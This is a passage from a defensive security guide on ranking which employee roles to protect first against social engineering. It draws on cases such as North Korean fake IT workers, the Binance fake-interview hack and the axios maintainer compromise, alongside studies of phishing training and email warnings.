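These cases show what one persuaded employee can do, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a company knows of ten successful calls to help desks in its industry. The success rate was one in two if attackers made 20 calls, but one in 200 if they made 2,000. The reports rarely include the number of attempts, and the failed attempts at Truecaller and Two Sigma became public only because the companies chose to talk about them.

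Victims also decide what to disclose. Unit 42 and Okta keep their customers anonymous, and the Justice Department identifies victims only by industry and location. Incident response companies mostly see organizations that had enough trouble to call for help, so Unit 42's 36% for social engineering and Mandiant's 23% for voice phishing don't describe a typical company. The most important missing detail is the deceived person's job, which companies have little reason to publish even when they have to report a loss to investors or the police.

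The figures for AI are even less certain. Hannasdotter writes that the FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related crime separately, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. That is about $40,000 per complaint, compared with millions in the New York case, so most of the complaints were probably about much smaller frauds. Palmer cites an estimate by the company Surfshark that deepfake fraud alone cost more than $1 billion that year. The two totals presumably use different definitions and sources. Both also depend on someone deciding that AI was involved. A victim who heard only a convincing voice often can't tell, so the totals can wrongly include human impostors and miss cloned voices.

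A company can collect some of the missing numbers itself. If its help desk logs every caller who fails the identity check, and finance logs every payment request that turns out to be fake, the company will know how many attempts its staff caught. It can use that count as the minimum number of attempts in the loss formula, without deciding whether any of the voices were cloned.

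## Find who admits new people, software and code

The list of actions that one deceived employee can complete should also include hiring someone, installing a program and publishing code. Each lets something from outside into the organization, where it can stay for months, even though none moves money directly. This work requires dealing with strangers, so telling the people who do it to distrust strangers would stop them from doing their jobs.

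| Job | Routine the attacker exploits | Action the attacker wants | What it opens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter or hiring manager | Interviewing unknown applicants | A job offer and a work laptop | Whatever the new employee can access | Strong: convictions, charges and government alerts |
| Software developer | Trying out tools and other people's code | Running a program | The developer's accounts, sometimes colleagues' computers | Strong, but from few cases |
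| Maintainer of shared code | Talking to companies that use the code | Running a program | Organizations that install the next version | Strong, but from few cases |
| System administrator | Installing software, granting access | Running a program or approving a login | Most of the organization's computers | Indirect |
| Contractor or outsourced support agent | Helping a client's staff they have never met | Access for an outsider | The client's accounts or records | Mixed |
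| Executive assistant | Handling an executive's mail and calendar | Opening a file or accepting a meeting | The executive's mailbox | Mostly reasoning |

### How AI helps a false applicant

The best-documented false applicants are remote IT workers who secretly work for North Korea. They get jobs abroad under false identities and send their pay to its government. The United States and ten other countries warn in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) that these workers also steal data and cryptocurrency. Once a false applicant is hired, the employer gives them a genuine account and any hardware key needed to log in, so even a hardware key gives no protection.

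*Thousands of North Korean IT workers are infiltrating corporate America* (Friden, 2026) reports that these workers use AI to write résumés and help answer interview questions. Recruiters can look for clumsy wording in the applicant's supposed native language. The 11-country alert still lists this as a warning sign, but it also says that language models can produce convincing profiles and messages.

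AI can also change the applicant's face. In January 2025 the FBI (2025) reported that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping in video interviews. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security company Nisos later infiltrated a group that used AI in interviews. A laptop farm is a place, often a private home, where an accomplice keeps work laptops online so their users appear to be in the country.

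Knowing about deepfakes doesn't reliably protect the interviewer. Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security startup and had studied deepfakes for years, almost fell for a fake candidate with an AI-generated résumé, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026). The candidate's link to North Korea is only suspected.

Many false applicants now use real people instead. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes Americans who take money to appear on camera, attend interviews, and provide fingerprints and urine samples. The FBI says the workers are turning to these helpers because employers and the police have become better at catching them. McKenzie's *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (2026) describes a woman one group recruited for her spoken English. She had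 no technical skills, but within days the group had booked her an interview with a client's chief executive. Software that looks for swapped faces would presumably not have flagged her.

### Where employers could have caught the hire

In 2025, the FBI advised employers to check whether job applicants share résumé text or contact details with other applicants. This check is suited to catching schemes that send out applications in bulk. But AI can reword a résumé for every employer, so a repeated phone number is probably a more reliable clue than repeated text.

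The identity check was the employers' best chance to stop a scheme for which two Americans were sentenced to prison in April 2026. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says that the scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get work at more than 100 US companies. A background check on a stolen identity may find nothing wrong, because it examines the record of the real person. The employers needed to confirm that the applicant was that person, for instance by meeting in person and comparing the applicant's face with a photo ID.

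In another case, employers shipped laptops for a supposed "Andrew M." to the Nashville homes of a man named Knoot, according to the Justice Department. Knoot installed remote-control software without permission, and a North Korean worker used it to do the job from China. The scheme ran from 2022 to 2023 and did not depend on AI. Handing over laptops only in person, after checking ID, would have made it much harder. An alert for unapproved remote-control software could have exposed the hire in the first days of work.

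Charges announced in October 2026 suggest that the same employers missed several chances to detect fraudulent hires. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two Americans of hosting laptops and helping workers use fake identity documents to get jobs or verify bank accounts. Closer checks of the documents, the delivery address or the salary account might have caught the workers. The address is the weakest of these clues, because each employer sees only its own laptop going to one home. The Justice Department (2026) counted about 187 seized devices in an operation that covered more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, an average of fewer than five per address, which is no more than a household might own.

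The FBI advises using many checks throughout employment because no single sign is reliable. If four checks each catch half of all false applicants and fail independently, together they catch 94%. But if an applicant pays someone to attend the interview, show the ID and take the drug test, those three checks may fail together, leaving one that catches only half. An employer therefore gains most from adding a check that the same helper can't pass, such as comparing the person at the interview with the one who later joins team meetings.

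Honest applicants can show warning signs too. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are fake, and a sign such as an odd-looking video feed appears in 60% of the fake ones and 5% of the genuine ones. The sign then flags 30 fake applicants and about 500 genuine ones. It is a good reason for another check, but rejecting everyone it flags would mostly turn away honest people.

A fraudulent employee's access is a greater risk to a company than the lost salary. Prosecutors say the scheme in the October charges earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 per company, and the companies presumably got some work in return. But some workers have threatened to leak company data unless they received large payments, according to the FBI advisory that Greig quotes. Recruiters who fill jobs with access to customer records or source code should therefore rank above those who fill jobs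 with little access. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical* reports that false applicants are moving beyond technology jobs, so the other recruiters still need attention.

### The engineer who wanted a new job

A fake job interview can also deceive the applicant. In October 2026 thieves compromised the computers of engineers at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and took $6.3 billion. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's report. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

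In June an engineer on the team that handles Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted another Binance engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets.

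A limited number of Binance engineers have direct access to the wallets, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The job-seeking engineer was apparently not one of them, so a list based only on wallet permissions would have missed the person whose mistake let the attackers in. A developer's reach has to include whatever an intruder can get to from their computer.

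The final harm also depended on the speed of the response. Binance received an alert about large transfers, but the last unauthorized one came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of the total.

An employee who is secretly looking for another job has a good reason not to ask the company's security team whether a recruiter is genuine, so advice to report anything suspicious is likely to fail against fake recruiters. A separate computer for running outside code would protect the company without requiring the employee to reveal the job search.

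Neither account mentions the use of AI in the interviews. A deepfake might have helped, but if the engineer had never seen the supposed chief executive before, any confident actor would have been enough. The documented AI use came later, when the attackers exploited Binance's own tool.

### One maintainer, many organizations

A maintainer looks after code that other programmers build into their own software. Jason Saayman was the lead maintainer of axios, a free package that programs use to send requests over the web. Techzine puts axios downloads at more than 300 million a week.

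According to Saayman, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attackers posed as the founder of a well-known company. They invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting, where a fake error message appeared. The supposed fix gave them remote control of his computer and the login they needed for npm, the public registry from which developers download axios.

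On 31 March 2026 they published two malicious versions. According to NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident*, the only change was an extra package that installed a remote-control program on Windows, macOS or Linux. The versions were online for only a few hours, but NVISO, which monitors other companies' networks, found them at several customers, mainly on developers' computers and in containers that run software.

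Developers and their automated systems download axios 300 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times an hour. The number of organizations that installed the malware is uncertain and smaller than those figures might suggest, because many projects stay on an older version and one company's systems can download the same package hundreds of times a day. Still, deceiving one person clearly exposed many organizations that had no contact with the attackers.

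A company that installed the malicious version could not have found this weak point by testing its own staff, because the attackers deceived someone outside the company. Its list should therefore include the outside packages its software installs automatically and the employees who can approve a new version. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided this attack, but would also delay urgent security fixes.

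Reports differ on whether the attackers used AI. Assured (2026) says they impersonated the founder with a deepfake. Saayman's own description, that the attackers had "cloned the company's founders' likeness", is less specific and could mean either a deepfake or copied photographs and a false profile.

### Fake meetings with real faces

The evidence on AI is clearer for a related scheme. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) attributes it to UNC1069, the group that security researchers blame for the axios attack. The hackers take over a victim's messaging account and invite the victim's contacts to a video meeting. In the meeting, the contacts see someone they know, then encounter a technical fault and receive instructions for a fix that installs malware.

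The familiar face usually comes from a real recording. The hackers secretly film each victim and play the video to the next target, and the FBI has seized more than 900 of these recordings. The hackers also use AI to make deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, according to the Justice Department statement in The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). A rule against installing anything to fix a meeting works against both real recordings and deepfakes, while training staff to spot AI-made video would help only against deepfakes.

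An employee can also verify the invitation by calling the supposed contact, as long as the call doesn't go through the account that sent it. The FBI says the hackers can read past conversations and write messages that fit them, so a correct reference to an old project is weak evidence of who sent the message.

This scheme can spread because every victim supplies new targets. Suppose the hackers invite 50 contacts of each victim. If 2% of them install the fix, each victim leads to one more on average, and the scheme keeps going. At 4%, the number of new victims doubles each round, while at 1% it halves. A modest drop in susceptibility could therefore help more here than against ordinary phishing, where one success doesn't automatically lead to another.

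The FBI says the hackers have stolen more than $400 million in 18 months and have tried to compromise shared code. It doesn't give the number of invitations, so the success rate is unknown.

### Why expertise doesn't offset an administrator's permissions

System administrators routinely install tools, run other people's scripts and grant access, and many can do so on every machine in the company. Attackers can use the same fake fault or tampered download on them as on developers.

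An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) said the fake meetings could deceive "even the most experienced technical and security conscious computer user". The official was announcing a success against the scheme, and so had reason to stress how convincing it was. But Saayman and the Binance engineers were technical people, and the phishing simulations gave no reason to treat IT staff as safe.

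Even if expertise makes administrators much less likely to be fooled, they may still be the bigger risk because their mistakes can cause much larger losses, as with the careful accounts clerk and the warehouse worker. Suppose each attempt on an office worker costs the company $2,000 on average, while an administrator's mistake costs $5 million. The administrator would be the smaller risk only if they complied with fewer than one attempt in 2,500.

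An employee's expertise doesn't protect their account if an attacker deceives somebody else. Clorox says this happened when its help desk let a caller into an IT security employee's account.

None of these cases clearly involves an attacker deceiving a system administrator, and published accounts often describe the target only as an "engineer" or "employee". Administrators belong near the top of the list because of their permissions, but nobody yet knows how often attackers target them or how often they comply.

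An administrator's reach also depends on how they work. If they read email on the computer they use to manage the company's servers, malware that arrives by email can reach the servers too. A separate account for administration may not be enough, because an intruder can wait on the computer until the administrator logs in to that account. In several cases, the hackers behind the fake meetings waited for months, sometimes more than a year, before stealing anything.

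### Contractors and outsourced support

Contractors can have as much access as employees, but the client often knows less about them. It may not have interviewed them, checked their documents or trained them. Contractors may also find it hard to tell who really works for the client, since they have never met most of its staff.

An FBI official said in July 2026 that the bureau had just found a North Korean remote worker doing work for the US federal government. 설 (2026), in the Korean news report *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력*, adds that the worker may have been a contractor, because direct government employees go through extensive background checks. That is an inference, since the official named neither the agency nor the job. In an earlier, better-established case, a Maryland man received a 15-month sentence for helping a North Korean in China work on a software contract for the US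 aviation regulator.

According to the FBI advisory that Greig quotes, some false workers who get a job with a Western company also subcontract it, paying freelancers, usually in South Asia or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. The person using the client's systems may then be unknown to both the client and the staffing agency.

A staffing agency can be part of the deception. McKenzie believes that one US agency is a front for the group that employed the interviewee with no technical skills, though this is one researcher's conclusion and not a court's. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises as fake North Korean IT workers wreak* reports that the FBI advises staffing firms to have robust hiring practices and audit them regularly. A dishonest agency's audit of itself would not protect the client, so the client needs to do its own identity checks on people with sensitive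 access.

Clorox's complaint against its help desk contractor remains the clearest case involving outsourced support staff. Digital Moneybox's *Binance Founder CZ Warns of North Korean Hackers* reports a claim that a hack of an Indian outsourcing company led to more than $400 million in losses at a large US cryptocurrency exchange. This is much weaker evidence because the claim is a passing remark by the founder of a competing exchange, and the hack may not have involved deceiving anyone.

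### Executive assistants

An executive's assistant may open the executive's mail, accept meetings, book travel and pass on instructions. This delegated access lets the assistant use part of the executive's authority. An attacker who gets into the assistant's account may be able to send a payment request from the executive's real address, which is more convincing than an imitation. AI could help an attacker make a request to the assistant sound like the executive, but there is no well-documented case of this here.

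A company can measure the access without waiting for such a case. If an executive and two assistants can all open the same mailbox, and each has a 5% chance of complying with an attempt, an attacker who tries all three has a 14% chance of getting in. Protecting the executive alone would leave that chance at nearly 10%.

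## Rank the roles, with a worked example

The list of harmful actions now covers money, accounts, hiring, software and code. So many people can take at least one of these actions that a company can't protect all of them equally well. It can decide whom to protect first in five steps:

1. List the harmful actions that an attacker could persuade an employee to take.
2. For each action, list everyone who can complete it alone, including contractors and people covering for absent colleagues.
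3. For each role on that list, estimate the five factors in the loss formula (people, attempts, probability of complying, probability that the action takes effect, and harm). Give a low, a likely and a high value for each.
4. Multiply the likely values and put the roles in order.
5. Find the uncertain number that could most easily change the order, and check it before spending money.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to managing cyber risk alongside a company's other risks, suggests making the estimates in small groups whose members challenge each other's assumptions. Estimators can also ask themselves whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies inside their range, which discourages ranges that are too narrow.

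Writing down each factor separately makes it harder to leave one out. In one NIST example, experts put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 60% and the cost of a successful attack at $2 million, which gives a risk of $1.2 million. That assumes every attack succeeds. With the 30% chance of success from another example in the same guide, the risk would be $360,000.

The fifth step saves work. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it can't change a decision. If a role stays at the bottom of the ranking under every plausible estimate, nobody needs a better estimate for it.

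### Four roles at an invented company

The numbers below are invented, although the 14% for sales matches the click rate for sales and marketing in the study of 36 organizations.

| Role | People | Attempts per person per year | Comply | Take effect | Harm | Expected yearly loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 12 | 1 | 5% | 50% | $2 million | $600,000 | $50,000 |
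| Administrators | 10 | 2 | 5% | 20% | $2 million | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Sales | 300 | 4 | 14% | 2% | $50,000 | $168,000 | $560 |
| Payments | 8 | 2 | 5% | 30% | $500,000 | $120,000 | $15,000 |

Sales staff comply about 168 times a year, while the other three roles together comply only two or three times. Yet sales accounts for 13% of the total expected loss, and the 12 people on the help desk account for 47%.

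Even a large error in the compliance rate for sales wouldn't put sales first. If sales staff complied three times as often, their yearly loss would be $504,000, more than the administrators' but still less than the help desk's. A single control, such as a better check of callers' identities, could change the order much more. If it cut the help desk's compliance rate from 50% to 5%, the help desk's loss would fall to $60,000, moving it from first place to last and putting administrators first.

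Loss per person is the better guide for measures priced per person. Suppose a measure costs $1,000 per person per year and halves the loss. Covering sales would cost $300,000 and save $84,000. Covering payments staff would cost $8,000 and save $60,000, so the measure is worth buying for them even though their total loss is the smallest. Total loss is the better guide for a change that costs about the same however many people it covers, such as a new rule in the help desk's software.

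### Which number could change the order

To find which estimate matters most, the company can change one at a time until two roles swap places. The help desk would fall behind the administrators if any one of its factors were more than a third lower than estimated, for instance if agents complied with 3% of attempts instead of 5%. Few companies could measure such a small difference, because 12 attempts a year produce less than one success on average. It makes more sense to treat the two roles as tied and protect both.

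Sales would rank first if its loss were about 3.6 times as high. That could result from a compliance rate of 50%, which is hard to believe, or from 7.1% of mistakes taking effect instead of 2%. The share of mistakes that take effect is much easier to get wrong. If the company simulates 50 mistakes by sales staff and its controls stop all but one, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anything from about 0.4% to 10%. Further tests of those controls would therefore be more useful than another phishing simulation.

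Errors in several estimates can also combine. NIST describes Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the head counts are exact, and each of the other four estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, independently of the others. The help desk's yearly loss could then plausibly be from $150,000 to $2.4 million. It would exceed the administrators' loss in a little over 60% of the draws, the loss from sales in about 85%, and the loss from payments in about 90%. The company can be fairly sure that the help desk belongs above sales, but reporting the help desk's loss as $600,000 without a range would overstate the precision of the estimate.

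A range calculated from guesses can look like a measurement, but it is only as reliable as those guesses. In another example, NIST takes one expert's three guesses for the cost of a phishing attack ($35,000, $50,000 and $80,000) and calculates an average of $52,500 and a 95% range of $25,500 to $79,500. However, the guide's own formula for the spread gives a range of $37,500 to $67,500.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result when two factors rise together. Cox (2008) raises this among several objections to such formulas in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Suppose half of the fraudulent calls to the help desk come at night, when agents comply with 8% of them and 80% of the resets take effect because no supervisor is there. By day, the figures are 2% and 20%. The averages are still 5% and 50%, but the expected loss is $816,000 instead of $600,000.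 Giving each shift its own row in the table solves the problem.

### Attacks that pass from role to role

The table treats each role as a separate target, so it leaves out the loss when an attacker uses a salesperson's account to deceive the help desk.

Attackers use one employee's account to deceive others. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examines phishing emails that attackers sent from hijacked staff accounts. Over seven months in 2018, 14% of a random sample of organizations had at least one such incident. Attackers used 17 of 154 hijacked accounts (11%) to take over at least 23 more. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a takeover only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from the new account.

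Most of these attackers sent large numbers of generic emails. The median rate was one new account compromised for every 542 colleagues they emailed, and only 7% of incidents used content specific to the recipient or the organization. AI could now use the stolen mailbox to tailor every email with little effort, so today's success rate may be higher than the 2018 rate.

Even a small chain can be expensive. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an incident at one large organization that affected seven accounts, took more than 2,000 hours of staff time and cost about $73,500.

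Some people in an attack chain supply only information. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes callers who learn what a help desk asks for before a reset. They then phone employees and help desks to collect those details about one person, and only then request the reset. An employee with no useful access can therefore still help an attacker reach someone else's account.

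To draw the chains, a company can put each role in a box and add an arrow wherever an account or a piece of information from one role would make another easier to deceive. It then estimates a probability for each step. With more invented numbers, the route from sales to the help desk looks like this:

sales mistake takes effect (3.36 a year) → intruder contacts the help desk (10%) → agent complies (20%) → reset takes effect (50%) → $2 million in harm

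The agent complies with 20% of these requests instead of the usual 5% because they come from a colleague's real account. Multiplying along the arrows gives $67,200 a year, which raises the annual loss from attacks that start in sales to $235,200. If intruders took this route in more than about 64% of cases instead of 10%, sales would rank above the help desk.

Even then, the help desk could be the better place to add protection, because the stronger identity check would cut the loss from this chain to $6,720 and also reduce losses from direct calls. A role where several arrows meet should therefore rank higher than it would based on its own row alone. The company should avoid counting the same loss twice, since its estimate of 12 attempts a year on the help desk may already include some from hijacked accounts.

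NIST uses the term "event tree" for a diagram that follows an attack forward in this way. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backward, which can reveal routes nobody had considered. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre includes attack trees in its risk management toolbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Attackers who switch targets

Once the help desk has a better check, attackers may target another role. FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider has moved from broad phishing to more targeted calls and uses business websites to work out a person's job. Its members frequently join a victim's incident response calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them.

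The loss per attempt is a rough guide to which role a well-informed attacker will target, though the company's loss may differ from the attacker's gain. In the invented example, the loss per attempt is $50,000 for the help desk, $20,000 for administrators, $7,500 for payments staff and $140 for sales. The new check reduces the help desk's figure to $5,000, so administrators become the most attractive target. If all 12 yearly attempts on the help desk moved to administrators, their expected loss would rise from $400,000 to $640,000, and the check would save the company $360,000 a year instead of $540,000. The check would still be worth having, but administrators would need protection sooner than the original table suggests.

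Because attackers can switch targets, dividing protection among targets may work better than concentrating it on the most likely one. Brown and Cox give an example from terrorism with two possible attacks, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

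If the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Dividing the defense between A and B then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. Dividing the defense loses this advantage if the attackers learn little from their research. Callers who probe a help desk to learn its procedures are doing this kind of research, so a company shouldn't spend its whole budget on the top row of the table.

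Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who sees the defender's ranking and avoids the top-ranked targets. The company should therefore show its table only to people who need it.

### Rare, very large losses

Suppose 95% of successful attacks on administrators cost $1 million and 5% cost $21 million. The average is still $2 million, so the ranking doesn't change, but the company has about a 1% chance each year of losing $21 million. If it couldn't survive that loss, it should put administrators first. A column for the worst plausible single loss would show this risk.

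There is little evidence for filling in that column. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* cites research in which 41% of organizations said their most serious insider incident cost $1 million to $10 million, and another 9% said it cost more. These figures cover only each organization's worst incident, and they presumably include deliberate theft by employees. Clorox says it lost $380 million after its help desk reset accounts for a caller, which is far above that range.

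### Published ways of scoring people and roles

The UK's National Protective Security Authority also starts from harmful acts in its *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023). It tells organizations to score each act from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, record their assumptions, and note which roles could carry out the act. After adding a protection, they should check whether the risk has moved elsewhere. This method needs less data than the loss formula and covers employees who do harm on purpose, so it is a sensible start for a small company.

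But the scores are too coarse to rank roles. NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* describes a fictional manufacturer with about 500 staff. The risk of an employee giving away a password, possibly through social engineering, scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which gives it top priority. But the role listed is "all staff", which doesn't help the company decide whom to protect first. Some of the priorities are also hard to follow. Damage to a robotic arm (4 for likelihood, 1 for impact) ranks above the sale of staff records (2 and 4).

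Software that scores employees automatically may be designed for a purpose other than deciding whom to protect. *AI-Driven IRM* (2025) proposes an insider risk score that adds up points for factors such as a user's privileges, activity and working hours. Its scoring table lowers the score for administrators with high privileges and raises it for guests and users with few privileges. That may make sense for detecting suspicious behavior, since administrators often do unusual things for good reasons. But a company that used the score to allocate protection would tend to neglect its administrators.

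Companies that sell security training disagree about what a risk score should include. Keepnet's *What is Human Risk Score* defines it as a single number for how likely a person or team is to cause an incident. CybSafe's *The game-changing impact of data-driven human risk management* (2023) argues that measuring risk requires considering impact as well as likelihood. Adaptive Security makes a similar point with two employees who have the same click rate, only one of whom can authorize a $5 million transfer. But it also describes combining everything into one index per person, and a company can't tell from such an index whether to train the employee or lower the payment limit. If the invented company scored its staff only on how often they comply, sales would rank first and the other three roles would tie for last.

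## Choose protections for each role and test them

Most companies respond to social engineering with training, often because regulators or insurers expect it. Training affects only one factor in the loss formula, the probability of complying, and recent studies suggest that phishing training changes it very little.

### What phishing training achieves

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person a simulated phishing email every month for eight months. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

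Click rates were 1.7 percentage points lower on average in the groups with training. They varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a password notice to 30.8% for a change in vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation email.

The click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails without training and 12.0% with it. If an attacker emails 20 people, that reduction lowers the chance of at least one click from 95% to 92%.

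One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. Only those who clicked saw it, more than half of page visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people finished the training only 24% of the time. People who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later than those who saw one but didn't finish. This may be because careful people are more willing to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt this, because finishing a plain text page brought no such benefit. But fewer people finished the exercises than the text pages, so the two groups of finishers may have differed in other ways.

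The hospital system also required a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This doesn't show how often employees would click without the course, but it is a poor sign for training meant to protect them for a year.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports results for 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm that tested mandatory training before sending a simulated phishing email. In the study, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and also practiced on sample emails, and 462 had no training until the study was over. Each person received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among the others, and the reporting rate was 9.7% and 8.9%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically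 significant.

The untrained group was small, so this result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The data are consistent with training lowering the click rate by up to about 2 percentage points or raising it by up to about 3.5. The 1.7-point benefit in San Diego falls within that range, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

Training may have helped more against emails that security staff had rated as hard to recognize. The gap between trained and untrained employees was 9 to 10 points more favorable to training for hard emails than for easy ones. But only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email, and in San Diego training did nothing against the most effective email.

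*Breaking Bad Email Habits* raises the possibility that phishing simulations can do harm. It follows 19,341 university employees through 17 simulations between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people learn from a friendly training page that clicking has no consequences.

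The data can't show that the page caused the increase, because everyone who clicked saw one. The study compares them with people who didn't click, and no adjustment can remove every difference between the two groups. The design of the page may still matter. The estimated increase was 6.2 points with a basic page, but only about 0.1 when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report such emails. The university didn't assign these designs at random, so the effect of the design is also uncertain, but a better page takes little effort to try.

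### The best case for training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* studied 20 companies where anyone who fell for a simulated email had to finish a short course before resuming work. The share of simulated emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to 4.2% within about six months and was still near that level at the end of the year.

Compulsory courses at least stop people from closing the page. But the study had no untrained group, and its emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced some of the improvement.

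The researchers also report that people who failed once and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But their data show only that about two thirds of those who failed did not fail again. Even without training, someone with the study's average risk of 5.1% per email would have a 77% chance of getting through five more emails safely.

Training might do more good by getting people to report phishing. The security company DomainTools notes in a blog post on Verizon's 2025 breach report that training in how to report seems to be helping. When someone reports a phishing email, the security team can delete the remaining copies before more colleagues click. At the German university hospital, 6.5% of recipients used the fake login page within 12 hours and 26% did so eventually. Deleting the email after 12 hours would have prevented about three quarters of the logins, but an attacker who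 needed only one would probably already have had it.

### Eleven changes to the inbox

Tolsdorf and colleagues used their second hospital simulation, the one with the cafeteria voucher, to test 11 measures that an ordinary email system can apply. They randomly assigned 587 people to each measure and another 587 to an unprotected email, which had a login interaction rate of 16.5%. The table shows how much each measure changed that rate.

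| Measure | All staff | Medical | Nursing and functional | Administration and IT | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's name hidden, address shown | −18% | −12% | +3% | +33% | −51% |
| "External" label in the sender field | −24% | −24% | −21% | +50% | −49% |
| "External" label in the subject line | −17% | 0% | −10% | +25% | −41% |
| "External" label as a banner | −53% | −35% | −41% | −58% | −67% |
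| "External" label in all three places | −58% | −59% | −62% | −25% | −64% |
| Phishing warning in plain text | −80% | −94% | −76% | −75% | −80% |
| Phishing warning in color | −83% | −77% | −76% | −92% | −87% |
| Color warning, sender marked untrustworthy | −94% | −100% | −83% | −100% | −97% |
| Delivery to the spam folder | −90% | −88% | −86% | −100% | −90% |
| Links disabled | −61% | −77% | −62% | −8% | −69% |
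| Warning page after a click | −44% | −12% | −38% | −25% | −69% |

The strongest warning reduced the rate from 16.5% to about 1%, a far larger effect than any of the training studies found. For staff as a whole, the first three measures had no statistically reliable effect.

When a measure seems to work for one group and not another, the difference may be due to chance. Among 162 other staff, such as technicians and kitchen workers, the warning page cut logins from about 39 to 12. Among 100 medical staff, it cut them only from 17 to 15. This gap would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if it were the only comparison. But comparing each pair of the four groups on all 11 measures gives 66 comparisons, and about three would look significant even if every measure worked equally well for everyone.

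For medical staff and for administration and IT, the groups were usually too small to tell whether a protection worked. In administration and IT, disabling links reduced the number of people who logged in from 12 to 11. With about 100 people in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 8. With a label in the sender field, logins rose from 12 to 18, a 50% increase that chance could easily produce. Even the three results of −100%, when nobody logged in, are compatible with a true login rate of up to about 4%.

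The strongest warning and the spam folder each cut logins by at least 83% in all four groups, so a hospital would have little reason to choose a different email warning for each group.

In the experiment, the team applied these two measures to emails it knew to be phishing, but a real system must recognize the phishing first. At Braunschweig, the spam filter missed almost every simulated email it examined. If a filter recognized half of all phishing emails, the strongest warning would prevent about 47% of logins. Disabled links and triple labels could then prevent more, because a company can apply them to every outside email.

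Some measures work badly in certain jobs when they apply to every outside email. A recruiter whose mail comes almost entirely from strangers would see the "external" label on nearly every message and probably stop noticing it. Disabled links would slow the recruiter down all day, and people may learn to copy the address into a browser without thinking. Tolsdorf and colleagues tested each measure only once, did not count false alarms, and regard their results as an upper bound. They also point out that people may give up on a cafeteria voucher if the link is blocked, but work around the block to reach their payroll account.

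### Match the protection to the action

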